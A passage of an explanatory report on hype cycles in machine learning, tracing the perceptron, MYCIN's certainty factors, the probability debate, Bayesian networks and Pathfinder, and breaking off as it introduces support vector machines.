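# Recurring hype cycles in machine learning: from graphical models and Bayesian methods to deep learning

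## What it means for a method to be in fashion

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing their rules by hand. Several times, its researchers have taken only a few years to abandon methods they had thought central to the field. Some of those methods later came back. Much of the field had given up on neural networks by the late 1990s, but nearly every prominent AI system of 2026 is built on them.

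### Learning from examples

A *model* is a formula with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. *Training* is the search for parameter values that make the model fit a set of examples, using a *loss function* to measure error. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) gives the example of predicting pneumonia. Researchers collect the records of people with and without the disease, choose features that might matter, and let an algorithm find the relationship that minimizes the overall prediction error.

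The usual search procedure is *gradient descent*. Suppose a model with one parameter, *w*, predicts *y* as *w* times *x*, and the only example has *x* = 2 and *y* = 6. Starting from *w* = 1, the model predicts 2, and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2*x*(*wx* − *y*), or −16, so raising *w* will reduce the error. Gradient descent moves *w* a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, *w* becomes 1.8, the prediction 3.6 and the squared error 5.76. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, where the error is zero.

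A *neural network* has thousands to trillions of such parameters, called weights, arranged in *layers*. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Without that function, each output of the network would be just a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it had. *Backpropagation* finds the slope for every weight by working backwards from the loss, layer by layer, with the chain rule of calculus. It takes only a few times as much computation as making a prediction. *Deep learning* means training networks with many layers in this way, usually on large data sets and graphics processors.

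### Reasoning about what the data do not show

Other methods start from probability. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another is true, and *Bayes' rule* turns such a probability around. Suppose 1 patient in 100 has a disease, a test detects 90 per cent of cases, and the test also comes out positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. Of 10,000 patients, 100 are ill and 90 of those test positive, while 9,900 are well and 495 of those test positive. A patient with a positive result therefore has the disease with probability 90/585, or about 15 per cent. In symbols:

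P(disease | positive) = P(positive | disease) × P(disease) / P(positive) = 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15

The 1 per cent is the *prior* and the 15 per cent is the *posterior*, the probability after seeing the data. If a second test errs independently of the first, the 15 per cent becomes the new prior, and another positive result raises the probability to about 77 per cent.

The disease here, like the topic of a document, is a *latent variable*, a quantity that is part of the model but never directly observed. *Inference* means computing the probabilities of latent variables from the observed data. Most of the computation is in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is a sum over every possible explanation of the data. One yes-or-no disease gives two explanations, but 100 yes-or-no latent variables give 2^100, and a computer checking a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years.

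A *probabilistic graphical model* can reduce that computation. It represents a joint distribution over many variables as a graph, where missing links show which variables are independent given others. If the 100 variables form a chain, each depending only on its neighbour, a program can sum them out one at a time with a few hundred multiplications. When many causes share many symptoms, the graph is densely connected and most of the saving disappears. When the latent variables are continuous, the sum becomes an integral, which often has no exact formula. Practitioners then approximate it by drawing random samples or by *variational inference*, which replaces the true posterior with the closest member of a simpler set of distributions. A fully Bayesian method treats the parameters as unknowns too, so training becomes an inference problem of the same difficulty.

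Graphical models are appealing largely because their assumptions can be inspected and their outputs include estimates of uncertainty, but each new case may need another round of inference. A trained neural network is appealing largely because it produces an answer in one pass through its layers, though it is hard to tell what a given weight means.

### Expectations, attention and performance

When people call a method fashionable, they may mean that they expect a lot from it, that many researchers are working on it, or that it beats other methods on some test. The term "hype cycle" covers all three without distinguishing them.

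Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, contrast expectations, which concern the future, with perceptions, which in standard theories of how innovations spread come from the experience of earlier adopters. Expected use can far exceed current use. Gartner (2026), the technology consultancy, found that 17 per cent of organisations had deployed AI agents and that more than 60 per cent expected to do so within two years.

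Research attention can be counted, though the count depends heavily on the comparison. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) searched a large database of academic publications for the vocabulary of neural networks and found 106,278 publications. A search for the vocabulary of "symbolic" AI, meaning expert systems, logic programming and similar rule-based work, found 65,522. They also tracked how much later papers cited each body of work. Symbolic AI gradually took the lead from the early 1960s, and neural networks became clearly dominant from the mid-1990s.

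That second date can be right even though machine-learning specialists were leaving neural networks for other methods in the same years. The database covers papers from many disciplines, and the comparison has no category for the methods the specialists were adopting. Neural networks could therefore gain on expert systems across the sciences while losing ground at machine learning's own conferences. The popular claim from 2019 that each decade has had its own technique is also about attention, and is little evidence of which technique worked best.

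Performance is a method's score on a defined task, and claims about it also need to specify the conditions. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) compare two hypothetical models, one that does better with little data and one that does better with a lot. Deep learning generally resembles the second, while support vector machines and graphical models often do better on small data sets. The ranking of two methods can therefore change with the amount of data, even if the methods stay the same.

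### Gartner's curve and its critics

The best-known model of technological fashion is Gartner's hype cycle, which its analyst Jackie Fenn drew in 1995. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes five stages. A breakthrough or public demonstration (the "technology trigger") brings publicity, usually before there are any usable products. Press coverage and start-ups multiply up to the "peak of inflated expectations". Early products disappoint, and the technology slides into the "trough of disillusionment", where vendors merge or fail. Improved products then carry it up the "slope of enlightenment", where adoption often starts well under 5 per cent, to a "plateau of productivity", which begins when roughly 30 per cent of the intended users have adopted it.

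Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, trace the hype cycle line to two theories, one of expectations that rise and fall in a wave and one of technical performance that follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) plots the two curves separately, as hype level and as engineering or business maturity, before adding them together. The recovery on the right-hand side comes from the S-curve, so anyone who draws the full line has already assumed that the technology will eventually work.

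The vertical axis of the hype cycle has no settled meaning. Linden and Fenn label it "visibility", later versions label it "expectations", and Shi and Herniman count this ambiguity among the model's weaknesses. Researchers who test the curve have used patents, press coverage and internet searches as proxies for the vertical axis, and these may not rise and fall together.

Linden and Fenn claim that most technologies follow the pattern because people react the same way whatever the technology. They also list exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, among them artificial intelligence, keep cycling between enthusiasm and disillusionment. "Ghosts" basically work but find too few users, and "extinct" technologies lose to a competitor before they mature. Expert systems, genetic algorithms and fuzzy logic, all AI methods that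 attracted hype in the 1980s, had shrunk to niche uses. The scheme is sensible as a description, and the phoenix label fits the history of AI rather well. But because the scheme has a name for every path, it is very hard to refute, and it gives forecasters no way to tell in advance which path a technology is on.

Most tests of the curve have failed to support it. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies with the published model. They suggest keeping the idea of hype and looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within ordinary life-cycle models, without assuming Gartner's shape. The writer David Gerard goes further, saying that no empirical studies support the curve. He notes that Howard Fosdick, whom Linden and Fenn credit with an earlier version of the idea, admits he never quantified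 the observation. Gerard also quotes Michael Mullany's retrospective on Gartner's yearly charts, which concluded that the median technology does not follow the cycle. Estimates of the cycle's length also vary. Linden and Fenn gave a "normal" technology five to eight years to cross the curve, while Gartner's Mark Raskino, interviewed for The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, says that a cycle can last anywhere from 10 to 30 years. A critic can therefore seldom show that a technology has run out of time.

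The evidence for the hype curve is weaker than it first appears. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study of 151 technologies as showing that most pass through all five stages. That study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen, 2020), uses Gartner's own charts from 2008 to 2017. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus judgement, so its progress along the charts reflects their opinions, and confirming the curve would require evidence from another source.

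Despite these objections, Shi and Herniman report that academic work has largely confirmed that hype occurs, with attention and expectations surging and then falling. One study they describe coded several thousand public statements about Dutch biofuels between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of this pattern for all three fuels it covered. There is much less evidence for a reliable recovery to a plateau, which may be why *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 simulation study, calls the evidence for hype cycles mixed. In machine learning, a fall in attention is therefore no sign that a recovery is coming.

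### Model families, paradigms and research programmes

Gartner's curve follows one technology at a time and leaves out rivals that compete for the same researchers. Dotan and Milli's "model-type" is a better unit. It is a group of models that extract patterns from data in a similar way, and their examples are neural networks, graphical models, decision trees and support vector machines. This report calls such a group a *model family*. A *turnover* happens when one family replaces another as the main object of research attention.

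On their account, a family is more than a technical category because researchers commit to it. A committed researcher takes some striking success as evidence that the family will do well on many other problems if people put more work into it. This kind of commitment was visible at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings, which held at least seven workshops devoted to deep learning alone.

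Researchers' commitment to a family of methods influences which problems they choose, because they try to fix that family's weaknesses. Deep learning has been poor at causal, logical and probabilistic reasoning, where other families are often stronger, and its adherents responded by trying to build those abilities into neural networks. Commitment also narrows the solutions researchers consider, since changing the number of layers is a smaller step than changing families. It directs effort towards what the family needs to succeed. For deep learning, that means large data sets, specialised processors and software that automates backpropagation, which make it easier for the next researcher to choose deep learning too.

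Dotan and Milli compare this with two ideas from the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that scientists spend most of their time extending the scope and precision of a shared *paradigm*, which in its narrowest sense is a widely accepted solution that others imitate. Researchers committed to a model family extend its early successes in much the same way. Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that a *research programme* has a core of hypotheses that its supporters protect, surrounded by auxiliary assumptions that they revise when a prediction fails. Newton's three laws of motion are such a core, and a physicist whose measurement conflicts with them will suspect the instrument first. A deep-learning researcher whose network performs badly can similarly adjust its settings, or blame a shortage of data or computing power.

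The comparison fails for theory, because Newton's laws are claims about the world and a model family does not appear to be a set of such claims. Researchers do hold hypotheses about a family, mainly that it will prove the most successful, but these are not part of the family itself.

Dhar applies Kuhn to AI more directly. He divides its history into the paradigms of expert systems, machine learning, deep learning and general-purpose pre-trained models. A paradigm gives way when researchers cannot get past some bottleneck, as when expert systems stalled on the labour of extracting knowledge from human specialists. The scheme works well for the move from hand-written rules to learning from data. But its paradigms are too broad to show a turnover between Bayesian networks and neural networks, because Dhar's machine-learning paradigm contains both.

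Working with families of methods also helps explain the comebacks. If a family contains no hypotheses, a run of poor results cannot refute it the way a failed prediction can count against a theory. The results show how the family performs with the data, computers and training methods of the day. Supporters who blame those conditions may be right or may be making excuses, and sometimes nobody can tell which until the conditions change.

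## From hand-written rules to Bayesian networks, 1957 to 1995

### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, proposed the perceptron, the best-known early neural network, in 1957. In its simplest form, it is a single unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a constant, is above zero, and 0 otherwise. When the unit wrongly outputs 0, the training rule adds the inputs to the weights, and when it wrongly outputs 1, the rule subtracts them. If any set of weights classifies all the examples correctly, this rule will find one after a finite number of corrections.

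Rosenblatt's group built a machine on this principle, using 400 photocells to sense images and electric motors to adjust the weights. Expectations far exceeded what it could do. In July 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy, which paid for the work, expected such a machine eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence.

Training cannot help when no suitable weights exist. The standard example is exclusive-or, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A unit with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and constant *b* would have to meet four conditions, one for each pair of inputs:

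- inputs 0 and 0: *b* ≤ 0
- inputs 1 and 0: *w*₁ + *b* > 0
- inputs 0 and 1: *w*₂ + *b* > 0
- inputs 1 and 1: *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, and adding the outer two gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0, so no such unit exists. Two layers are enough. One unit computes OR, another computes AND, and an output unit returns 1 when OR is 1 and AND is 0. But Rosenblatt's rule could train only the output unit, because it provided no way to calculate how much each lower-layer unit had contributed to an error.

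Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved much more general results in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They studied machines in which fixed detectors, each connected to some of the points in an image, feed a single trainable unit. To decide whether the number of black points is odd, such a machine needs at least one detector connected to all the points. To decide whether a figure is in one piece, it needs detectors connected to a number of points that grows without limit as the image grows. In both cases, most of what the machine was supposed to learn must be built into the fixed detectors. The theorems do not cover networks with several trainable layers. Minsky and Papert offered only their judgement that extending the work to such networks would probably prove sterile.

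Research on neural networks began to decline before the book appeared, according to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), which drew on interviews with the researchers and the officials who had funded them. Minsky encouraged the popular account that the book killed this research, telling an interviewer for a 1981 profile that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book and that it had put a stop to them. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, which sponsored Rosenblatt, recalled that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA had chosen symbolic AI. Denicoff was sure that Rosenblatt was failing to raise more money well before 1969. Two other leading groups, Bernard Widrow's at Stanford University and one at the Stanford Research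 Institute, had already left the field. The citation counts by Cardon and colleagues fit this timing, with symbolic AI pulling ahead from the early 1960s.

Rosenblatt kept working until his death in 1971 on a perceptron called Tobermory, which he hoped would see, hear and speak. His colleague David Block answered Minsky and Papert in a 1970 review, arguing that no perceptron enthusiast would regard the single-layer machine as typical and that the abilities of larger machines were mostly unexplored. He was right on both points, but he could not offer a reliable way to train larger machines.

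Olazaran concludes that the mathematics did not require the field to give up on multilayer networks, and that the field did so because symbolic AI had the money, the digital computers and the institutions. He is right about the theorems but gives too little weight to the lack of a training method, which he himself lists among the unsolved problems. Backpropagation became widely known only in 1986, and until then a sceptical funder had good reason to put the money elsewhere. The book most likely provided a mathematical justification for a choice that ARPA and several laboratories had already made. Denicoff's rule of thumb was that any programme makes 80 or 90 per cent of its progress within a few years. The rule was badly wrong for neural networks, though it would have looked right at any time in the following fifteen years.

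### Expert systems and certainty factors

Symbolic AI's main commercial product was the expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge written as if–then rules. Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues at Stanford developed MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend treatment for blood infections and, later, meningitis. One of its roughly 500 rules identified a gram-positive, spherical bacterium growing in chains as *Streptococcus*, with a strength of 0.7.

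MYCIN needed such strengths because the doctors who supplied the rules used phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to". In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the MYCIN team recall that they first meant to use probabilities, but this required too many numbers. A complete probabilistic description lists a probability for every combination of values. With *n* yes-or-no variables there are 2^*n* combinations, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, the description needs 2^*n* − 1 numbers. Ten variables need 1,023, and thirty need more than a billion.

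The usual shortcut, now called *naive Bayes*, was to assume that findings are independent once the disease is known. A program then needs only one probability for each pair of disease and finding, plus a prior probability for each disease. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams (1976) points out that even these were too many to estimate for most realistic applications, and that nobody knew how much harm the independence assumption did.

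The MYCIN team's substitute was the *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). For evidence *e* that favours a hypothesis *h*, the formal definition is

CF(*h*, *e*) = (P(*h* | *e*) − P(*h*)) / (1 − P(*h*))

In MYCIN, a rule's certainty factor is the fraction of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. In practice, specialists supplied a number that felt right. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, MYCIN combined them as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so 0.7 and 0.4 made 0.82. When a rule's own condition was uncertain, MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by the condition's. Nobody had to estimate a prior, and in principle a specialist could add a rule without changing the others.

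MYCIN at first calculated its belief in a hypothesis by subtracting the total evidence against it from the total evidence for it. The program ignored any belief of 0.2 or less. Eight or nine supporting rules could raise the total in favour to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of 0.8 would then reduce the belief to 0.199, so MYCIN would ignore it. To fix this, the team began in about 1977 to divide the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals, which gives more than 0.99 in the same case.

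MYCIN nevertheless did well in a blind test. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, took ten difficult meningitis cases and collected prescriptions from MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, two less senior doctors and a medical student. They also included the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists rated all the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They accepted 65 per cent of MYCIN's, an average of 55.5 per cent of the faculty members' and 30 per cent of the student's. The test covered only ten cases, and MYCIN worked from written summaries, but few programs of the time had been assessed by independent judges.

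This success came mostly from MYCIN's large and careful body of medical knowledge and had little to do with the exact certainty factors. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the same ten cases with every rule's factor rounded to a coarser scale. When they allowed only the sizes 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases but the recommended drugs changed in only three, because one drug often works against several organisms.

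A system that had to name the single most likely disease would have had less room for error. Adams showed that certainty factors can rank hypotheses in the wrong order. Suppose some evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of another from 0.2 to 0.8, where both may be true. Their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks first. This happens because MYCIN treated the certainty factor as a measure of belief, when it actually measures the change in belief.

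Adams also found that much of the scheme was ordinary probability theory with strong, implicit independence assumptions. These assumptions restrict the numbers a specialist may give. If a disease has a prior of 1/11 and one finding supports it with strength 0.7, a second finding can have a strength of at most about 0.04, because a higher value would imply a probability above 1. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, similarly concluded that certainty factors are consistent with probability only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis, and given its negation, and the rules form a tree. He added that these conditions rarely hold in practice.

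Suppose three newspapers report an accident, and each report supports the claim with a certainty factor of 0.6. MYCIN's formula combines them into 0.936. If all three papers copied the same agency story, the answer should be 0.6, because the second and third reports add nothing. But rules that each link one newspaper to the accident cannot represent that shared source.

Expert systems still became the first big commercial success in AI. According to Olazaran, Japan's trade ministry launched a ten-year, $850 million computing project that emphasised AI in October 1981, and the American and British governments responded with their own programmes. Expectations later fell, and expert systems shrank to niche uses.

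### The argument over probability

By the mid-1980s AI researchers could choose among certainty factors, fuzzy logic, the Dempster–Shafer theory of belief functions and several other schemes for handling uncertainty. Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, argued that all of them were unnecessary. He thought their inventors had wrongly equated probability with frequency. No hospital will ever have enough patients with exactly the same symptoms to measure how often they had a particular infection. But a program can still assign the infection a probability from very little data if probability means a degree of belief given the evidence.

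To fill in the missing numbers, Cheeseman proposed the principle of *maximum entropy*, which chooses the most even distribution that agrees with whatever is known. For example, someone who knows that a die is loaded, but not which face it favours, should give a six a probability of 1/6. When nothing is known about how the findings interact, the same principle leads to conditional independence. Cheeseman considered it an advantage that later data could contradict this assumption, because a contradiction would show that some information was missing.

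MYCIN's builders had defended certainty factors with a paradox. An expert might agree that three findings make *Streptococcus* 70 per cent likely, yet deny that the same findings are evidence against it to a degree of 0.3. Cheeseman answered that the paradox ignores the prior probability. If the probability of *Streptococcus* was 1 per cent beforehand, the findings raise it to 70 per cent and lower the probability of everything else from 99 per cent to 30, so they are evidence only for *Streptococcus*.

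Supporters of belief functions objected that a single probability cannot distinguish ignorance from well-founded uncertainty. Cheeseman imagined a box that prints decimal digits. The probability that the next digit is a 7 is 0.1 before anyone has seen the output, and it is still 0.1 after 10,000 digits in which every digit appeared equally often. He agreed that something has changed, and showed that ordinary probability can express the change as a spread around 0.1, which shrinks to about 0.003. The spread affects a decision only if the person deciding can gather more evidence.

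The replies mainly concerned how much these examples proved. Lotfi Zadeh, who invented fuzzy logic, published a "negative view" in 1986, arguing that probability theory cannot adequately represent vague expressions such as "most" or "tall". Cheeseman had already proposed treating vague categories as probable resemblance to a prototype, and neither man persuaded the other. When Cheeseman restated his case in 1988, the journal *Computational Intelligence* printed it alongside commentaries from both sides.

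Cheeseman also relied on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which shows that any scheme that measures plausibility with a single number and meets a few reasonable conditions must be equivalent to probability theory. Davis objects in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* that such theorems establish only that some probabilistic model exists, which may not be useful. This is the better criticism, because it matches the complaint that had driven the MYCIN team away from probability. Cheeseman had shown that probabilities were coherent and that the alternatives often were not, but not how a program with a hundred binary variables could store the probabilities or compute with them. Finding the maximum-entropy distribution can mean working over all 2^100 combinations.

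### The burglar alarm

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, supplied the missing representation, the *Bayesian network*. He introduced the term in 1985 and set out the theory in a 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. A Bayesian network, also called a *belief network*, is a graphical model in which arrows run to each variable, or node, from its *parents*, the variables that directly influence it. No path along the arrows may return to its starting point. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Once its parents' values are known, a variable is independent of all others in the network except its descendants.

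Pearl's favourite illustration was a burglar alarm, and the usual version comes from the AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. A burglary nearly always sets off a house's alarm, and an earthquake sometimes does. Two neighbours, John and Mary, have promised to phone the owner if they hear it. John sometimes mistakes another noise for the alarm, and Mary sometimes misses it.

| Variable | Parents | Probability of "yes" |
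|---|---|---|
| Burglary (B) | none | 0.001 |
| Earthquake (E) | none | 0.002 |
| Alarm (A) | B and E | 0.95 with both; 0.94 with burglary only; 0.29 with earthquake only; 0.001 with neither |
| John calls (J) | A | 0.90 if the alarm rings; 0.05 if not |
| Mary calls (M) | A | 0.70 if the alarm rings; 0.01 if not |

A full joint table for five yes-or-no variables needs 2^5 − 1 = 31 numbers. This network needs 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10, because the probability of any complete situation is a product of table entries:

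P(B, E, A, J, M) = P(B) × P(E) × P(A | B, E) × P(J | A) × P(M | A)

The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. A network of 100 yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each needs no more than 800 numbers, while the full table needs about 10^30. A specialist can also give a sensible estimate of how often John calls when the alarm rings, while the probability of one particular combination of all five variables is very hard to guess.

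Suppose both neighbours call and the owner wants to know the probability of a burglary. The earthquake and the alarm are unobserved, so the calculation removes these variables one at a time.

1. Average over earthquakes. With a burglary, the alarm rings with probability 0.002 × 0.95 + 0.998 × 0.94 = 0.94002. Without one, it rings with probability 0.002 × 0.29 + 0.998 × 0.001 = 0.001578.
2. Combine the calls. If the alarm is ringing, both neighbours call with probability 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. If it is silent, they both call with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.
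3. Average over the alarm. With a burglary, the probability of two calls is 0.94002 × 0.63 + 0.05998 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.5922. Without one, it is 0.001578 × 0.63 + 0.998422 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.001493.
4. Apply Bayes' rule. Burglary scores 0.001 × 0.5922 = 0.000592, and no burglary scores 0.999 × 0.001493 = 0.001492. The posterior is 0.000592 / (0.000592 + 0.001492) ≈ 0.284.

Two calls therefore raise the probability of a burglary from 0.1 per cent to about 28 per cent. It stays well below half because burglaries are so rare.

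Suppose the owner then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake. Repeating the calculation with E fixed at "yes" lowers the probability of a burglary to about 0.3 per cent, since the earthquake accounts for the alarm. Pearl called this *explaining away*. It is very awkward to reproduce in a system like MYCIN, because a rule from alarm to burglary adds the same support whatever else is known. Whoever writes the rules would have to foresee the earthquake and include it in that rule. The network needs no special rule because the effect follows from the ten numbers.

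In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe described the limitations of certainty factors, which Shortliffe had helped devise for MYCIN, and concluded that belief networks overcome many of them.

### Computing exact answers

The alarm calculation also illustrates Pearl's general algorithm, *message passing*. John's call is represented by two numbers, 0.90 and 0.05, the probabilities that he would call if the alarm rang and if it did not. Mary's call is represented by 0.70 and 0.01. The alarm node multiplies the corresponding numbers to get 0.63 and 0.0005, averages over whether the alarm rang and whether there was an earthquake, and passes 0.5922 and 0.001493 up to the burglary node, which multiplies them by its prior. Each message summarises all the evidence on one side of a link, so a node can do its calculation without a description of the rest of the network.

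Messages in the opposite direction work the same way. One sweep towards a chosen node and one sweep back give the posterior of every variable in the network. For tables of a fixed size, the computation grows in proportion to the number of variables. Pearl published the method for trees in 1982, and he and Jin Kim soon extended it to any network that has only one path between each pair of nodes when the direction of the arrows is ignored.

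The method breaks down when there are two paths, because evidence can then reach a node by both routes and count twice. Smoking, for example, causes both lung cancer and bronchitis, and either can make a patient short of breath. Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter, both statisticians, published a remedy in 1988 that is now known as the *junction-tree* method. Their example was an imaginary chest clinic with eight variables: a recent visit to Asia, smoking, tuberculosis, lung cancer, bronchitis, "tuberculosis or cancer", an abnormal X-ray and shortness of breath. The method turns the looped graph into a tree of groups:

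1. Link any two variables that have a child in common, such as tuberculosis and lung cancer, and then ignore the direction of the arrows.
2. Add links until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it. In the clinic, one new link between lung cancer and bronchitis is enough.
3. Find the largest groups in which every variable has a link to every other. The clinic has six, none with more than three variables.
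4. Join the groups into a tree, arranged so that a variable in any two groups also appears in every group between them.
5. Pass messages between neighbouring groups, where each message is a table over the variables that the two groups share.

The answers are exact. The clinic's six tables have 40 entries in total, while the full joint table has 256. The method is practical only when the largest group is small, because a group of *k* yes-or-no variables needs a table of 2^*k* entries. For an image of 30 by 30 black or white points in which each point depends on its neighbours, even the best arrangement has a group of at least 31 variables, whose table has more than two billion entries.

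Gregory Cooper, who had helped run the MYCIN rounding experiment, proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*. A fast method that worked for all networks would also give fast methods for thousands of problems in scheduling, logic and routing, for which nobody has found one. The proof starts from one of those problems, deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold at once, and each clause holds if at least one of its three statements does.

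Cooper's construction turns the formula into a network. Each true-or-false variable becomes a node with no parents and a one-half probability of being true. Each clause becomes a node that is true exactly when at least one of its three statements holds, and further nodes combine the clauses so that the last node is true exactly when every clause is. The probability that the last node is true is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. This probability is above zero exactly when the formula can be satisfied, so an algorithm that computed it quickly for every network would also quickly determine whether any such formula can be satisfied.

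The result concerns the worst case, and inference is easy in many useful networks, but hard networks also arose in practice. Around 1990 researchers built a probabilistic version of QMR, a diagnostic program for internal medicine, that linked roughly 600 diseases to some 4,000 findings. They kept the tables small by assuming that each disease independently has some chance of producing a finding, which requires about one number per link. Inference still took a great deal of computation, because each positive finding makes all the diseases that might explain it dependent on one another. Researchers working on networks like this turned to approximate methods.

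### Pathfinder

Pathfinder, an expert system for diagnosing lymph node diseases from tissue samples, is the best case for judging what the change of method achieved, because its builders tried several methods on the same problem. According to *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, the project began in 1983 as a collaboration between Stanford and the University of Southern California. More than 60 diseases can affect the lymph node, 25 of them benign. Unlike MYCIN, which could choose a drug that covered several possibilities, Pathfinder had to help a pathologist tell these diseases apart.

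*Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes how the Pathfinder team tried alternatives to probability because early probabilistic methods were limited, then returned to it. Heckerman compared three ways of combining evidence within Pathfinder, including naive Bayes and a method related to Dempster–Shafer theory. In her lecture slides on graphical models, the computer scientist Daphne Koller divides the system's development into four versions, of which the first used rules and the second did better with naive Bayes.

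The third kept naive Bayes but improved the probabilities. The builders removed those that the expert had wrongly set to zero. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities together, so a single mistaken zero rules out a disease however strongly the other findings point to it. The builders also changed the questions they asked, because experts gave better estimates when comparing how common one finding is in two diseases than when comparing two findings in the same disease.

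The fourth version was a full Bayesian network, which dropped the false assumption that all findings are independent given the disease. It agreed with an expert panel in 50 of 53 cases, against 47 for naive Bayes. A three-case difference is weak evidence that the network's extra structure mattered, but the result does show that a system built on probability could work at this scale. The separate evaluation of Pathfinder rated its diagnoses as good as those of the expert who had supplied its knowledge. Heckerman and Nathwani report in *Toward Normative Expert Systems Part II* that the network produced its lists of possible diagnoses efficiently, so Cooper's worst case did not arise. Practising pathologists and trainees began using a commercial version, Intellipath.

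Building Pathfinder still required a patient specialist, as building MYCIN had. In 1985 Cheeseman had complained that experts would give one probability estimate and later a completely different one, and had urged AI researchers to derive expert systems directly from data. Bayesian networks made this possible, because a program can estimate each table in a network by counting cases. In 1992 Cooper and Edward Herskovits published a method for learning the arrows as well as the tables. In 1995 Heckerman, Dan Geiger and David Chickering showed how to start from an expert's network and revise it with data.

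## Kernels and graphical models displace neural networks, 1995 to 2011

### Neural networks after 1986

After David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation in 1986, neural networks quickly came back into fashion. The Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS, now NeurIPS) started the following year and grew into machine learning's leading meeting. By 1990 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories had a five-layer network, LeNet1, that could read handwritten digits from US mail. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence recalls in *Don't Panic* (2016) that in the 1990s the chain rule seemed to be the only mathematics a newcomer needed.

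A standing complaint about backpropagation was that gradient descent only moves downhill, so it can stop in a *local minimum*, a valley that is not the deepest one. Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and its loss is *w*⁴ − 2*w*² + 0.3*w* + 2. The lowest point is near *w* = −1.04, where the loss is 0.69, and a shallower valley lies near *w* = 0.96, where the loss is 1.29. A search that starts at *w* = 0.5 moves into the shallower valley and stays there, because the slope at the bottom is zero. A real network has thousands of weights, and two runs from different starting points can end with different errors. A researcher with a bad result could not easily tell whether the search had got stuck, the network had the wrong shape, or there were too few examples.

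Users of neural networks also had to choose the number of layers and units, the non-linear function, the step size, the starting weights and when to stop training. A lecture slide from the geographers at the University of Leeds, *Some Neural Headaches*, lists more than 50 architectures, long computer runs and subjective decisions that smacked of "black art". The slide is undated and is weak evidence on its own, but *Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2015) describes the same frustration among researchers in the late 1990s, who had no principled framework to guide these choices. They also had little theory to explain when a network that fitted its training examples would do well on new ones. A network with too many weights could *overfit*, which means fitting accidents of the training data that do not recur.

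### The support vector machine

In *Support-Vector Networks*, Cortes and Vapnik (1995) offered an answer to each complaint. They too worked at Bell Laboratories, and they based their method on a theory of generalisation that Vladimir Vapnik had been developing since the 1960s.

Suppose the examples are points on a sheet of paper, some black and some white, and a straight line can separate the two colours. Usually many lines can. The *support vector machine* (SVM) picks the line with the widest empty strip around it, and the width of that strip is the *margin*. If *yᵢ* is 1 for a black point and −1 for a white one, the task is to

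minimise **w** · **w**, subject to *yᵢ*(**w** · **x***ᵢ* + *b*) ≥ 1 for every example *i*

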